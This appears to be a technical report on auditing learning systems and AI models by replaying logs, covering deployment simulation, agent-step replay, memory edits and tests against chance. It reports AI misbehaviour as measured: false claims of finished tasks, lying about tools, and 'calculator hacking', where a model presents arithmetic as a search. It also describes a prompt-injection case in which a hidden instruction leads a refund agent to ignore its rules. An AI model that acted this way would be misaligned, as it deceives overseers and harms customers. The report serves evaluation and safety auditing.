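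Training each copy only on its own users' data avoids this but gives each copy less data. Si instead keeps the pooled data and weights each record by how likely it was to come from each version. Suppose users are split evenly, and long videos make up 80 per cent of the new version's recommendations and 40 per cent of the old one's, so they make up 60 per cent of the pooled data. When training the new version, each long-video record gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 1.33 and each short-video record gets 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5, which restores the 80–20 mix. In Si's simulations, weighting gave less biased and less variable results than the alternatives, but the method depends on estimating the weights accurately.

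| Method | When to use it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen log | The question is only what the learner took from the record, or later data hardly depended on the learner | Missing the data that the record led the system to collect |
| Reweighted log | Choices were random with known probabilities, and there are many separate runs with few later choices | A few runs with huge weights, or reactions to something outside the log |
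| Simulator | The auditor knows how the environment works, or has tested the simulator under more than one decision rule | A wrong model of how people or surroundings respond |
| Live rerun | The effect on future users matters, and the risk to them is acceptable | Shared training data, or users who now behave differently from those in the log |

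## Replaying language-model conversations and agent runs

Each message in a chatbot conversation responds to the one before. Similarly, in an agent's run, the result of one tool call shapes the next. If an auditor changes one step, the recorded steps after it may no longer follow from it. How much of the record stays usable depends on whether the auditor changes the model, a single step of a run or the agent's stored history.

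### Past conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. They could generate each candidate model's reply and grade it directly, so they did not need importance weights. Their roughly 1.3 million conversations came from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, invented facts and false claims to have finished a task. After its release, the same automatic graders scored a sample of its real replies.

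OpenAI also tests new models on difficult prompts taken from real conversations where earlier models misbehaved. The researchers compared these prompts with the simulation on nine kinds of forbidden content across three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92 per cent), and the difficult prompts predicted 7 (54 per cent). Three of the five cases where only the simulation was right concerned extremist content. No model had given a bad reply to the difficult prompts on that subject, so those prompts could not show a change. Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation predicted the direction of 84 per cent of the large changes.

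A forecast that takes much less work is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. The simulation won in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. For example, GPT-5.2 had lied about its tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies, and the simulation forecast a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4, close to the real rate of 207. An auditor doesn't know before release which categories will change that much, so they can't use the simulation only for those.

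OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The rate under GPT-5.2 had been 11, so assuming no change would have been much closer.

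The team registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two mistakes, and both corrections favored the methods the simulation was compared with. No version of the forecasts significantly outperformed the assumption of no change.

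Rare failures need other tests. If a model fails once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one failure.

### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the live service, or because people send the new model different messages from the ones they sent the old model. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed it on its own users' conversations. That gave them three rates to compare:

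- GPT-5.4's simulated rate on conversations from GPT-5.2's users, which was the original forecast;
- its simulated rate on conversations from its own users;
- its real rate.

The first two rates come from the same simulation, so a difference between them reflects the change in conversations. Faults in the simulated environment account for any difference between the last two, which come from the same period of use. If the rates are 10, 12 and 36 per 100,000, the change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the environment for a factor of 3, for a total error of a factor of 3.6. When one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1, they partly cancel, so a forecast may be close to the true rate despite both errors.

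The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated replies with different software from the live service, and they have since corrected this.

An auditor can look for such faults before release by replaying the old model, unchanged, on its own conversations and comparing the simulated rates with the real ones. This baseline is a *placebo replay*. If the rates differ by a factor of 3, the auditor has little reason to trust a forecast for the new model.

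### Why later messages go stale

The simulation discards the rest of the original conversation after inserting the new reply, because the user's next message was a response to the old one. Suppose someone asks for a dinner recipe, the old model suggests peanut curry, and the user writes, "I'm allergic to peanuts. What else?" If the new model suggests lentil soup instead, that message no longer makes sense. It also gives the new model information about an allergy that might never have come up. Frozen-log replays have the same problem whenever later inputs depend on earlier decisions.

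Users often react to what an assistant has just done. According to *PersonaForge* (2026), they pointed out errors in 38.7 per cent of multi-turn sessions with tool-using assistants, and 36 per cent of those corrections came after the assistant had run a tool.

In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much stale messages can distort a test. They built 490 scenarios in which a simulated user reveals requirements over several turns, then makes a final request that may conflict with them. For example, the user might keep adding features to a simple spreadsheet until it becomes a major software project, then ask for a plan to finish it in two months. Normally the simulated user reacts to each of the model's replies.

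The researchers paired models that had passed a scenario with models that had failed it. When they gave the failing model the user messages from the passing model's conversation, 45.8 per cent of the failures became passes. The reverse swap turned 54.2 per cent of passes into failures. When a model received messages from its own earlier conversation, only 3.6 per cent of results changed. Yet in a broader comparison, the overall pass rate was 35.0 per cent with recorded messages and 36.5 per cent with a user who reacted to the model's replies. An average can therefore look accurate even when many individual results are wrong.

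Cutting the conversation at the new reply removes the stale messages that follow, but the earlier part still contains the old model's replies. Chen and colleagues also had models write only the final reply in another model's conversation. About 60 per cent of results then switched to match the other model's. The scenarios are designed to lead models to continue on a wrong course, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. In OpenAI's data, replacing GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4's own changed the simulated rates by at most a factor of about 2.5.

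Researchers can still use recorded messages to answer a narrower question, such as whether a model's own earlier replies made its later ones worse. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced one reply with the word "Acknowledged", replayed the recorded user messages and let the model write its later replies again. Of 237 conversations that had gone badly, 151 contained at least one reply whose replacement improved the final answer.

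Some of that improvement could have been luck, because a second attempt at a conversation chosen for its bad result will often go better anyway. The researchers therefore took 40 conversations with one model and compared edited replays with unedited ones. The edit improved the result in 57 of 219 comparisons, made it worse in 35 and left it unchanged in 127. On average this was a real gain, which shows that the earlier replies affected the later ones when the user messages stayed the same. It does not include any effect the edits might have had by changing what users wrote, a limit that Li and colleagues state.

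To follow a changed conversation further, an auditor needs a simulated or real user. A simulated user introduces its own errors, although Chen and colleagues found that switching the language model behind theirs changed each tested model's pass rate by at most 4 per cent. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts, so they kept to one reply. Using one reply is reasonable for counting bad replies, but it cannot show harm that builds up as a person and a new model respond to each other.

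### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested whether auditors could use a public collection, WildChat, instead. Its conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when volunteers received free access to older ChatGPT models in exchange for sharing what they wrote. The researchers had three newer models rewrite the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

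The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50 per cent. They are useful for finding large differences between models, but not accurate enough to certify that a particular rate is below a limit.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. Replaying WildChat conversations revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about its real rate, although the conversations came from models without that fault. Ninety-five per cent of the forecasts were off by less than a factor of about 11. The errors were much larger for six categories linked to longer tasks and tools, such as false claims of finished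 work. WildChat has few conversations involving longer tasks and tools, and about two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages.

A model's private reasoning helps a grader tell a deliberate falsehood from a mistake, but outsiders usually can't see it. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

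Sheahan and Carroll also collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging artificial conversations that probe for serious misbehaviour. The two measures ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. This might mean that ordinary conversations reveal a tendency towards serious misbehaviour, or that both scores mostly measure common faults such as poor refusals. GPT-5.4 could also favour OpenAI's models, since OpenAI made it.

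These tests show what an outsider could achieve, but OpenAI's own staff ran them, using the company's full safety software and checking the forecasts against private records. An outsider could run the same kind of replay through a public service, but couldn't measure the forecasts' error.

### Replies that act on the world

If two models answer the same conversations under the same conditions, a difference in their average behaviour is due to the change of model. This conclusion applies to the next reply, and it is harder to reach when the model uses tools to write that reply. A coding agent may delete files or send network requests, and letting an unreleased model do so on live systems could cause the harm the audit is meant to forecast.

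Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 runs by coding agents inside OpenAI. The simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services. To check its realism, they gave another model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulator lacked the extra information, the model picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time. When the simulator had all of it, the model did so 49.5 per cent of the time, about what guessing would produce.

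That is a large improvement, but GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, so the judge may miss the same errors as the simulator. The simulator's responses can also be convincing but false. If the new model issues a deletion command that was not in the original run, the simulator may report that it succeeded when the real system would have refused it. The replay can show that the model tried to delete the files, but not what damage would have followed.

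Another approach reuses recorded tool results as long as the new model makes the same calls. *Tokengeist* (2026) gives the model up to eight attempts to produce a call that matches the record closely enough, and otherwise uses the recorded call. This keeps the history coherent but steers the new model towards the old model's actions, so it would be a poor way to find out how differently the new model would behave.

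### Redrawing one step of a run

After an agent fails, its operator usually wants to know which step to fix. The step that did the damage may only have carried out an earlier decision. *Causal Agent Replay* describes a support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund call only carried out the decision made in the step before it.

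To replay a decision, an auditor keeps everything before a chosen step, has the same agent decide again and continues the run to its end. The auditor repeats this many times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the recorded failure. This is the basic test because only chance can make the replays differ from the original run. An auditor can also force a particular action, replace a tool's response, edit the history or switch to another model from that step on.

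Suppose the agent follows the hidden instruction 40 per cent of the time and always issues the refund once it has decided to.

| Step redrawn | Reruns that end in a wrong refund | Change from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40% | −60 points |
| Decide on the refund | 40% | −60 points |
| Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

Redrawing an early step also redraws every later one, so the agent gets another chance to make the right decision. This makes looking up the order seem to matter as much as the decision, although the lookup has no effect on the result. The size of the effect alone therefore can't show which step was the cause.

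*Causal Agent Replay* instead picks the latest step at which redrawing still has an effect, meaning that the confidence interval for the change excludes zero. It calls this step the point of commitment. In this example, it is the decision on the refund, because redrawing any later step does not make the run succeed.

This rule identifies the last step at which the failure could have been avoided, which may not be where the failure began. The step it identifies can also depend on the number of reruns. Suppose the agent notices its mistake 5 per cent of the time just before it issues the refund. If the auditor reruns that step 20 times, about one rerun should avoid the failure, and the interval would still include zero. With 200 reruns, about ten should avoid it, and the refund call would become the step identified as responsible. An auditor should therefore decide beforehand how large an effect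 has to be to count.

The paper tests the method on small artificial runs with planted causes. In a three-step run where only the middle step mattered, the rule picked that step, and redrawing the last step had no significant effect. In another run, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, and each did so 30 per cent of the time when redrawn. Redrawing both left a 9 per cent chance of failure, a drop of 91 percentage points. The effects of redrawing each step alone added up to more than that. The estimated Shapley values, which divide the total effect among the steps, were 44 and 45 points for these two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step.

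These checks show that the calculations work when the causes are simple and the steps few, but not how well the method works on a long run by a real agent. The amount of computation is also a problem, since 20 reruns for each of 66 steps would take 1,320 continuations.

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, reduce the computation needed by replaying only a random selection of steps. For each selected step, they restore the tools to their state before the decision, run both the action the agent took and an alternative, and let the same agent finish the task from each. A separate model predicts the difference in final score for every step. The replays then correct its errors much as in the doubly robust method, with each correction divided by the step's probability of selection. In an artificial environment where the researchers could calculate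 the exact answers, replay reduced the typical error from 0.116 to 0.067. The estimate for a single step can still be far off, so the method is better suited to auditing many decisions than to investigating one.

### Placebo replay for proposed repairs

A repair may seem to work only because the agent got a second try. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use placebo replay to remove that effect. They give a model the full record of a failed run and ask it for one step to change and one action to put there. They restore the environment to just before that step, carry out the new action and let the original agent continue five times. They also continue five times from the same point with the agent's original action. The score is:

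causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

In the runs, agents handled refunds, product recalls and stock in the simulated office of an online shop. The environment always gives the same response to the same action. Before making a change, the researchers replayed every recorded step and checked that each response matched the recorded one exactly. A program checked the final state, including refunds to the cent, so no language model had to judge success.

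One failed run had 44 steps and ended without a correct email to the customer. Seven of the 13 models proposed a corrected email at step 43 that led to success in all five continuations. The original action succeeded in one of five, so these repairs scored 80 points. Another model changed a refund amount at step 42. None of its five continuations succeeded, while three of five did with the placebo, so it scored −60. With only five continuations of each kind, a gap of that size can easily arise by chance, so the scores for single runs are rough.

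Canale and Soulis used 62 failures, selected because the agents failed repeatedly and rarely recovered when restarted just before their first irreversible action. Agents restarted at a random step with the original action still succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time, probably because many of these restarts came earlier and gave them more decisions to make again. Without this placebo, a useless diagnosis could have appeared to cause those successes.

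Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51.3 points (95 per cent interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, with 32.3. None of the 78 pairs of models differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons, so the results don't support a ranking. The models also ran at different levels of effort, and Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 15.2 points when the researchers let it reason for longer. There were five failures that no model could repair, perhaps because some runs contained several independent mistakes.

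A placebo also solves the problem with redrawing early steps. Keeping a step and letting the agent continue afresh is the same as redrawing the next step. In the refund example, the agent issues a wrong refund 40 per cent of the time whether the lookup is redrawn or kept, so the lookup has no effect of its own. The rate is also 40 per cent when the decision is redrawn, but 100 per cent when it is kept, so the decision accounts for the whole 60-point difference.

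Even a repair that beats its placebo may not identify the original mistake. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the payment could work. An operator who only wants to prevent the loss can choose either, but an auditor who has to explain the failure also needs to know why the agent skipped the policy.

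In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, but this is weaker evidence. They try up to three corrections at a step and hold the step responsible if any of them turns failure into success, with no placebo for comparison. If each attempt had a 27.7 per cent chance of succeeding by luck, at least one of three would succeed 62 per cent of the time. Only their programming tests ran the corrected version. For the other 354 repairs, a language model predicted whether the correction would have worked.

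All of these replays need an environment that the auditor can return to an earlier state. *Causal Agent Replay* uses imitation tools and excludes tools with real side effects. Rerunning a live refund 20 times could pay the customer 20 times, and the auditor can't take back emails the agent has sent. Using a copy of the database and blocking outgoing messages avoids these problems, but the replay then shows only how the agent behaves in the copy, not whether a bank would have stopped the payment or how the customer would have replied.

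### Changing what an agent remembers

An agent that stores the results of past attempts may learn from the scores, or it may have picked up a habit unrelated to them. Suppose its history contains strategy A with a score of 0.9, followed by strategy B with 0.1, and it chooses A. That choice is consistent with following the higher score, taking whichever strategy comes first, or preferring the label "A".

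*REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by changing the history in four ways, rebuilding the agent's memory each time and asking the same question again. The table shows what each simple rule would choose. A and B in the last three columns refer to the original strategies, even when the labels change.

| Change | History the agent receives | Follows the score | Takes the first record | Prefers the label "A" |
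|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A 0.9, B 0.1 | A | A | A |
| Swap the scores | A 0.1, B 0.9 | B | A | A |
| Reorder intact records | B 0.1, A 0.9 | A | B | A |
| Swap the labels in both the history and the list of options | B 0.9, A 0.1 | A | A | B |
| Swap the labels in the history only | B 0.9, A 0.1 | B | B | A |

The last two histories look identical, but "B" refers to different strategies in them. When the options are relabelled too, "B" refers to the original strategy A, so only the names have changed. When the options keep their old labels, B is still the original B but now has A's score and A's place in the order. Each rule produces a different pattern of choices across the table, so an auditor can tell the rules apart without seeing inside the agent.

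Ordinary tests can miss these differences. Xu and colleagues trained five pairs of small memory systems to choose the option with the highest total score. One system in each pair added up the scores, and the other processed the records in sequence. The two systems in each pair made identical decisions on the original test histories and with an empty memory. When the researchers changed the order of the records but not their contents, the paired systems disagreed on 54 to 80 per cent of decisions. Only the sequential system's decisions changed, because a sum is the same in any order.

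The training histories always came in four blocks of eight records, with all the high scores in one block, so the sequential system could rely on that arrangement without losing accuracy. The experiment shows that ordinary tests can miss this fault, but not how common it is in deployed agents.

GPT-6 Astra, a much larger model, did not have this fault in a similar test. Swapping the scores changed about 81 per cent of its decisions, after the researchers subtracted the variation between repeated requests. Reordering intact records changed no decisions. The model always chose the option with the highest average score.

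The software around a model can still make order matter. In another test, an agent's memory held 16 records and discarded the earliest arrivals when it was full. Restoring the same records from a backup in a different order changed which ones it kept. This changed about 57 per cent of the agent's decisions, but lowered their average quality only from 0.673 to 0.668. A changed decision isn't necessarily worse, so an auditor has to measure both how many decisions change and how good they are.

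False scores did more damage. Xu and colleagues gave an agent the results of eight past experiments, let it run three new ones and asked it to submit a final design. When they swapped the old scores, the quality of the final design fell from 0.618 to 0.359, even though the agent had seen three correct new results. A random search starting from the same false history did better, at 0.443. In a separate test on 24 programming bugs, swapped scores changed the agent's first choice of patch about 60 per cent of the time but its final choice only 17 per cent of the time, apparently because running the patches corrected many of the early mistakes.

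These alterations show whether a decision resulted from the link between actions and scores, the order of the records, or the labels. They do not show which single record mattered. They also do not show whether the original scores were right, because an agent that follows scores perfectly will also follow wrong ones. The published tests used short lists of options, so an agent that writes free text or chooses from a continuous range would need different alterations.

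Changing an agent's memory also leaves the systems it acts on unchanged. Suppose an agent has already refunded a customer and an auditor alters its history to record that the refund failed. If the agent still has access to the payment system, it may pay again. It may also check the account, find the first refund and act on that instead of the altered memory. The auditor can avoid a second payment by recording the agent's next decision without carrying it out, but the test then shows only what the agent chose given the altered memory. To find out what would have happened next, the auditor needs a copy of the payment system whose records match the altered history.

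## Testing a finding against chance

A learning system can favour suggestions for one person week after week even when there is nothing to learn. An auditor who notices this pattern in an app therefore can't conclude from this pattern alone that the app has learned what works for that person.

Suppose an app's suggestions have no effect on someone, so each day's results are as likely to count for the suggestions as against them. If the app bases its forecast on the running total, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the total will be on the same side of zero for at least 90 per cent of a 90-day period. An early lead tends to last because each new day adds little to the total. The feedback loop between the app's choices and its data can make it last even longer.

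A test that counts each day as separate evidence can make one lucky week look like months of consistent results. A better test compares the pattern with what the same program produces when the suspected effect is absent.

### Rerunning the program without the effect

A placebo replay changes nothing, but this test removes the effect under investigation:

1. Define the pattern and a score that measures it.
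2. Build a simulated world that resembles the log but lacks the effect.
3. Run the actual learning algorithm in that world many times, with new random choices each time.
4. Count how often the simulated score is at least as extreme as the real one.

The count gives a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect:

p = (1 + number of simulated results at least as extreme) ÷ (1 + number of simulations)

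Ghosh and colleagues developed this method for HeartSteps. For each person, they fitted a formula that predicted steps from the context and from whether the app had sent a suggestion. They then set the effect of a suggestion to zero and kept the variation that the formula could not explain. Suppose the formula predicts 300 steps plus 50 for a suggestion, and the log shows 420 steps after one. The unexplained part is 70, so in the simulated world that half hour brings 370 steps whether or not the app sends anything. (The researchers actually worked with logarithms of step counts.)

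The researchers reran the HeartSteps algorithm 500 times for each person, starting each run with the same week of fixed probabilities. Location, temperature and past step counts stayed as recorded, but the running count of prompts changed with the algorithm's new choices.

### What survived in HeartSteps

The researchers first tested whether, for some users, the app had learned a consistent preference. Each night the app forecast how much a suggestion would help. For each user, the researchers calculated the share of days on which the average forecast was positive, and counted a pattern if this share was at least 90 per cent or at most 10 per cent. Of the 91 users, 63 had enough usable days.

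They also tested whether the forecasts depended on particular features of the context. They compared groups of forecasts within three-day windows, such as those made at home or work with those made elsewhere. They counted a difference as a pattern if one group had the higher average in at least 90 per cent of usable windows. Only 12 people's records had enough variety in location for that test.

| Pattern in the forecasts | People who showed it | 500 simulated trials without the effect |
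|---|---|---|
| Consistent preference in either direction | 18 of 63 | About 20 per cent had a more extreme count |
| Consistently for sending | 17 of 63 | None had as many |
| Consistently against sending | 1 of 63 | All had more |
| Depends on how variable the person's activity was | 39 of 60 | None had as many |
| Depends on location | 7 of 12 | None had as many |
| Depends on recent use of the app | 4 of 43 | Nearly all had at least as many |

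Chance could easily have produced the total of 18, but it is unlikely to have produced 17 people with a preference for sending. Both can be true because the simulated trials produced many more preferences against sending than the real trial did. This is probably because the algorithm subtracted an allowance for the burden of frequent suggestions before deciding whether to send one. If suggestions have no effect, that allowance alone can push the forecasts below zero.

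The researchers looked at the separate directions after finding that the combined count was unremarkable, which gave them extra chances to find something. But multiplying the p-value for the 17 by three, to account for the three versions of the question, still gives only 3 ÷ 501, or 0.6 per cent.

They also compared each of the 18 people's patterns with that person's own 500 reruns. Thirteen of the patterns almost never appeared without an effect, while the other five could plausibly have been luck. One user's forecasts had favoured sending on every usable day, which never happened in that user's reruns.

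The variability feature recorded whether a person's steps at that time of day had varied more than usual over the past week. For most of the 39 people, the app had come to favour suggestions when activity was steadier. A single person's graph could still mislead. One user's forecasts had always been higher in steady periods, but one of two randomly chosen reruns without the effect nearly matched this, and its score was extreme enough to count as a pattern.

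The paper gives the number of people who showed the pattern for location as 8 in one passage, but as 7 in the summary table, two figure captions and a later passage, so 7 is more likely to be right. The conclusion is the same either way, because no simulated trial reached 7.

Dependence on recent use of the app, which the researchers call engagement, did not pass the test against chance. The designers had expected this feature to be useful, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the designers reconsider how to define it.

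### When the simulated world is wrong

These results depend on the formula for steps, which assumes that each person's response to suggestions stayed the same throughout the trial. The reruns also reused the previous day's recorded step count as context. Suggestions sent during the trial may have raised that count, so traces of the effect could remain in reruns that were meant to exclude it.

The rerun algorithm also differed slightly from the one used in the trial. Some sensor data had arrived late, and the app had used estimates in the meantime. The formula for the sending probabilities had also changed partway through for a few users. The reruns used the corrected data and the intended formula, so they tested the system as designed.

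More data may not make the simulated world accurate enough. In *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) study a system that tries two options equally often in the first half of an experiment, then uses only the apparent winner in the second half. To test a claim about option 1, the auditor also has to estimate option 2's success rate. When the two options' success rates are nearly equal, a small error in that estimate changes how often the simulation picks option 1 for the second half. Simulations built from ordinary estimates gave false-alarm rates up to 12 percentage points above the target.

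Their remedy is to set the other options' success rates slightly too high in the simulation. The formula adds about 0.09 to an estimate based on 400 trials and 0.02 to one based on 10,000. In the designs they studied, the simulated system then tends to try option 1 less often, so option 1's average varies more and the test is less likely to mistake chance for a finding. They proved that this controls false alarms in large samples for three kinds of design. The proof covers the average results of options and the differences between them, but not patterns in a system's forecasts.

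*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the HeartSteps method to Oralytics, the toothbrushing app. The researchers used data from 72 participants to examine 16 situations. For each, they ran 500 simulated trials in which prompts had no effect in that situation. In one situation, a participant had been brushing poorly, had received prompts about 45 per cent of the time and had not opened the app the day before. The app's forecast for morning prompts in this situation rose during the real trial, as if the app had learned that they worked. The forecasts in the simulated trials looked much the same, so the apparent learning was probably chance. In two other situations highlighted in the paper, the real forecasts moved clearly away from the simulated ones.

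They also checked how closely the simulated world matched the trial. Participants did no brushing at 47.3 per cent of simulated decision times and 47.7 per cent of real ones, and when they did brush, the average was about 131 seconds in both. The match is reassuring about ordinary brushing, but it doesn't show that the model is right about the effect of prompts. The researchers assumed that a prompt could never reduce brushing and replaced any negative effect with zero. In the worlds meant to have no effect, they set the effect to zero for an average day. On other days it could be slightly positive but never negative, so its average across all days was probably a little above zero. That could exaggerate the evidence in situations where the app seemed to learn that prompts did not help.

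The auditor can test whether suggestions had any effect without simulating outcomes. If they had no effect on anyone, a person who walked 300 steps on Tuesday would have walked 300 steps whatever the system suggested. The auditor can therefore keep every recorded outcome and rerun only the random choices. Simon and Simon (2011), in *Using randomization tests to preserve type I error*, recommend this method for clinical trials because trends over time can seriously bias standard tests of adaptive data.

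Nair and Janson (2023), in *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data*, extend the idea and show that such tests can be exact for a log of any size if the auditor knows the algorithm. The simple version requires that choices don't affect later contexts. It is also useless for a deterministic system, which would make the same choices in every rerun, so they developed a weighted version that can work for such systems. But a test that keeps outcomes fixed can't show whether a real effect depends on location, because that requires knowing what people would have done after a different choice.

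### When the definition decides the answer

Ghosh and colleagues repeated their analysis with nine combinations of cut-offs for what counted as a pattern and who had enough data. The findings about the 17 people and the three features held in all nine. The p-value for a preference in either direction varied considerably, so an auditor could have made that result look stronger or weaker by choosing the cut-offs after seeing the results.

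A pattern in the forecasts also doesn't show that personalising helped anyone. Suppose a suggestion adds 50 steps when activity is steady and 20 when it is variable. The app could correctly learn this difference, but if suggestions have no downside, the best rule is still to send one every time. Personalising raises the average only if the best choice differs between people or situations.

In *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, Li and Brunskill (2026) test whether a personalised rule does better than the best single choice. They use part of the data to find both, compare them on another part, and average the results over many random splits. The test needs no simulated world, but its theory assumes independent records, so it does not directly apply to a system that learns as it goes.

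### Fixing the analysis in advance

An auditor can prevent convenient choices by registering the analysis before seeing the results, as OpenAI did with its first forecasts for GPT-5.4. For HeartSteps, a registration might read:

> We will count people whose forecasts favour sending on at least 90 per cent of usable days. We will exclude anyone with usable data on fewer than a quarter of days. We will run 2,000 simulated trials with no effect, using the attached code and seeds, and report a finding if p is below 1 per cent.

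The auditor deposits this text and the code with someone else and labels any later change as exploratory. In clinical trials, the learning system itself may need to be registered. Trella and colleagues explain that the US National Institutes of Health requires this for trials it funds, because changes during a trial make it hard for others to know what participants received.

Registration is less useful if the auditor has already explored the log. In that case, the auditor can look for patterns in half of the participants and test them on the other half. This suits HeartSteps, which learned separately for each person. Oralytics used a single model for everyone, so data from one half influenced the choices made for the other.

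The auditor should also decide in advance how to split the data. Li and Brunskill's method found no significant benefit from personalising treatment in a depression trial, but a simpler method that uses a single split reported a benefit in 8 of 100 random splits.

### Correcting for many comparisons

If an auditor runs independent tests on 20 features that have no effect, each at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Even a few extra tests matter. The protocol for *StratosPHere 2*, a trial of two drugs for high blood pressure in the lungs, gives an expected overall false-alarm rate of 10 per cent with two hypotheses and 19 per cent with four.

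The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 20 features, each p-value has to be below 0.25 per cent. The correction can also require more reruns, because 500 can't give a p-value below 1 ÷ 501, or 0.2 per cent. Testing all 63 HeartSteps users individually would require p-values below 0.08 per cent, and therefore at least 1,259 reruns each, so none of the 13 individual patterns could have met that standard with 500. About three of the 63 users would pass an uncorrected 5 per cent test by chance. Thirteen is far more than that, but some of the 13 may be false.

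Correcting for multiple tests doesn't fix a test that is itself invalid. Robertson and Wason (2019), in *Familywise error control in multi‐armed response‐adaptive trials*, show that a standard test can give too many false alarms in an adaptive trial even after a Bonferroni correction. *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery* (2026) sets the threshold for each test from simulations in which there is no effect. Robertson and Wason warn that simulations alone do not guarantee error control, and offer tests proven to control errors when outcomes are normally distributed.

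### Planting a known effect

An audit may find nothing because it is not sensitive enough. To check this, the auditor can add an effect of known size to the data and see whether the analysis detects it.

Li and Brunskill did this with records from 10,214 participants in a trial of Job Corps, a US training programme. For those who had joined at 18 or 19, they added $30 to weekly wages in the comparison group and subtracted $5 in the programme group. This created a reason not to assign that age group to the training. Their test detected a benefit from using age to decide who should be trained, estimated at $10.10 per person per week, with a 95 per cent interval of about $4.70 to $15.50. The simpler method missed the benefit in 11 of 100 random splits.

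Job Corps had assigned people at random, so the researchers could change the wages afterwards. For an adaptive system, the auditor has to add the effect to the simulation and rerun the learner, because a real effect would have changed the learner's later choices.

To test the HeartSteps finding about app use, for example, an auditor could simulate 200 trials in which suggestions add 10 per cent to steps only when the person has recently used the app a lot. If the analysis found this pattern in 170 of them, failing to find it in the real log would be good evidence against an effect of that size. If it found the pattern in only 30, failing to find it in the real log would mean little. The analysts should also receive some simulated logs with no planted effect, without knowing which are which, so that the auditor can measure false alarms too.

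### Having a second team repeat the analysis

Even a registered analysis can contain a coding mistake or depend on an unusual assumption. *The efficacy of personalized psychological interventions in adolescents* cites a study in which 12 research teams received the same client's data and recommended what treatment should target. Their methods and the reasons for their recommendations differed widely.

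For an audit, the second team should get the log and the question but not the first team's code or answer. If the first team finds 17 people with a preference for sending and the second finds 12, they can exchange their lists of excluded people, then their definitions of a usable day, changing one choice at a time until the counts agree. If the difference comes from a mistake, they correct it, but if both definitions are reasonable, the report should give both counts.

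A second team might have caught the conflicting location counts in the HeartSteps paper. It would also have had to ask what minimum share of usable days the analysis required, because the paper gives 60 per cent in one place and 25 per cent in others. Ghosh and colleagues published their code but could not release the participants' data, so only a team with permission to use the records could repeat the full analysis.

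## Meeting legal requirements for logs and repeatable audits

A second team can repeat an audit only if the records still exist and the team can legally use them. As of December 2026, the rules in the table require records, risk assessments or tests. None creates a general duty to replay past decisions or to estimate what would have happened under different ones.

| Rules | Who keeps what | For how long | Who may inspect | Replay or counterfactual tests |
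|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Providers and deployers keep the automatic logs they control, and providers keep technical documentation | Logs at least six months, documentation ten years | National authorities and the EU's AI Office | Neither |
| EU Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines | Platforms keep the documents behind their risk assessments | At least three years | Yearly independent auditors and regulators, and approved researchers for some data | Neither, though auditors may run experiments |
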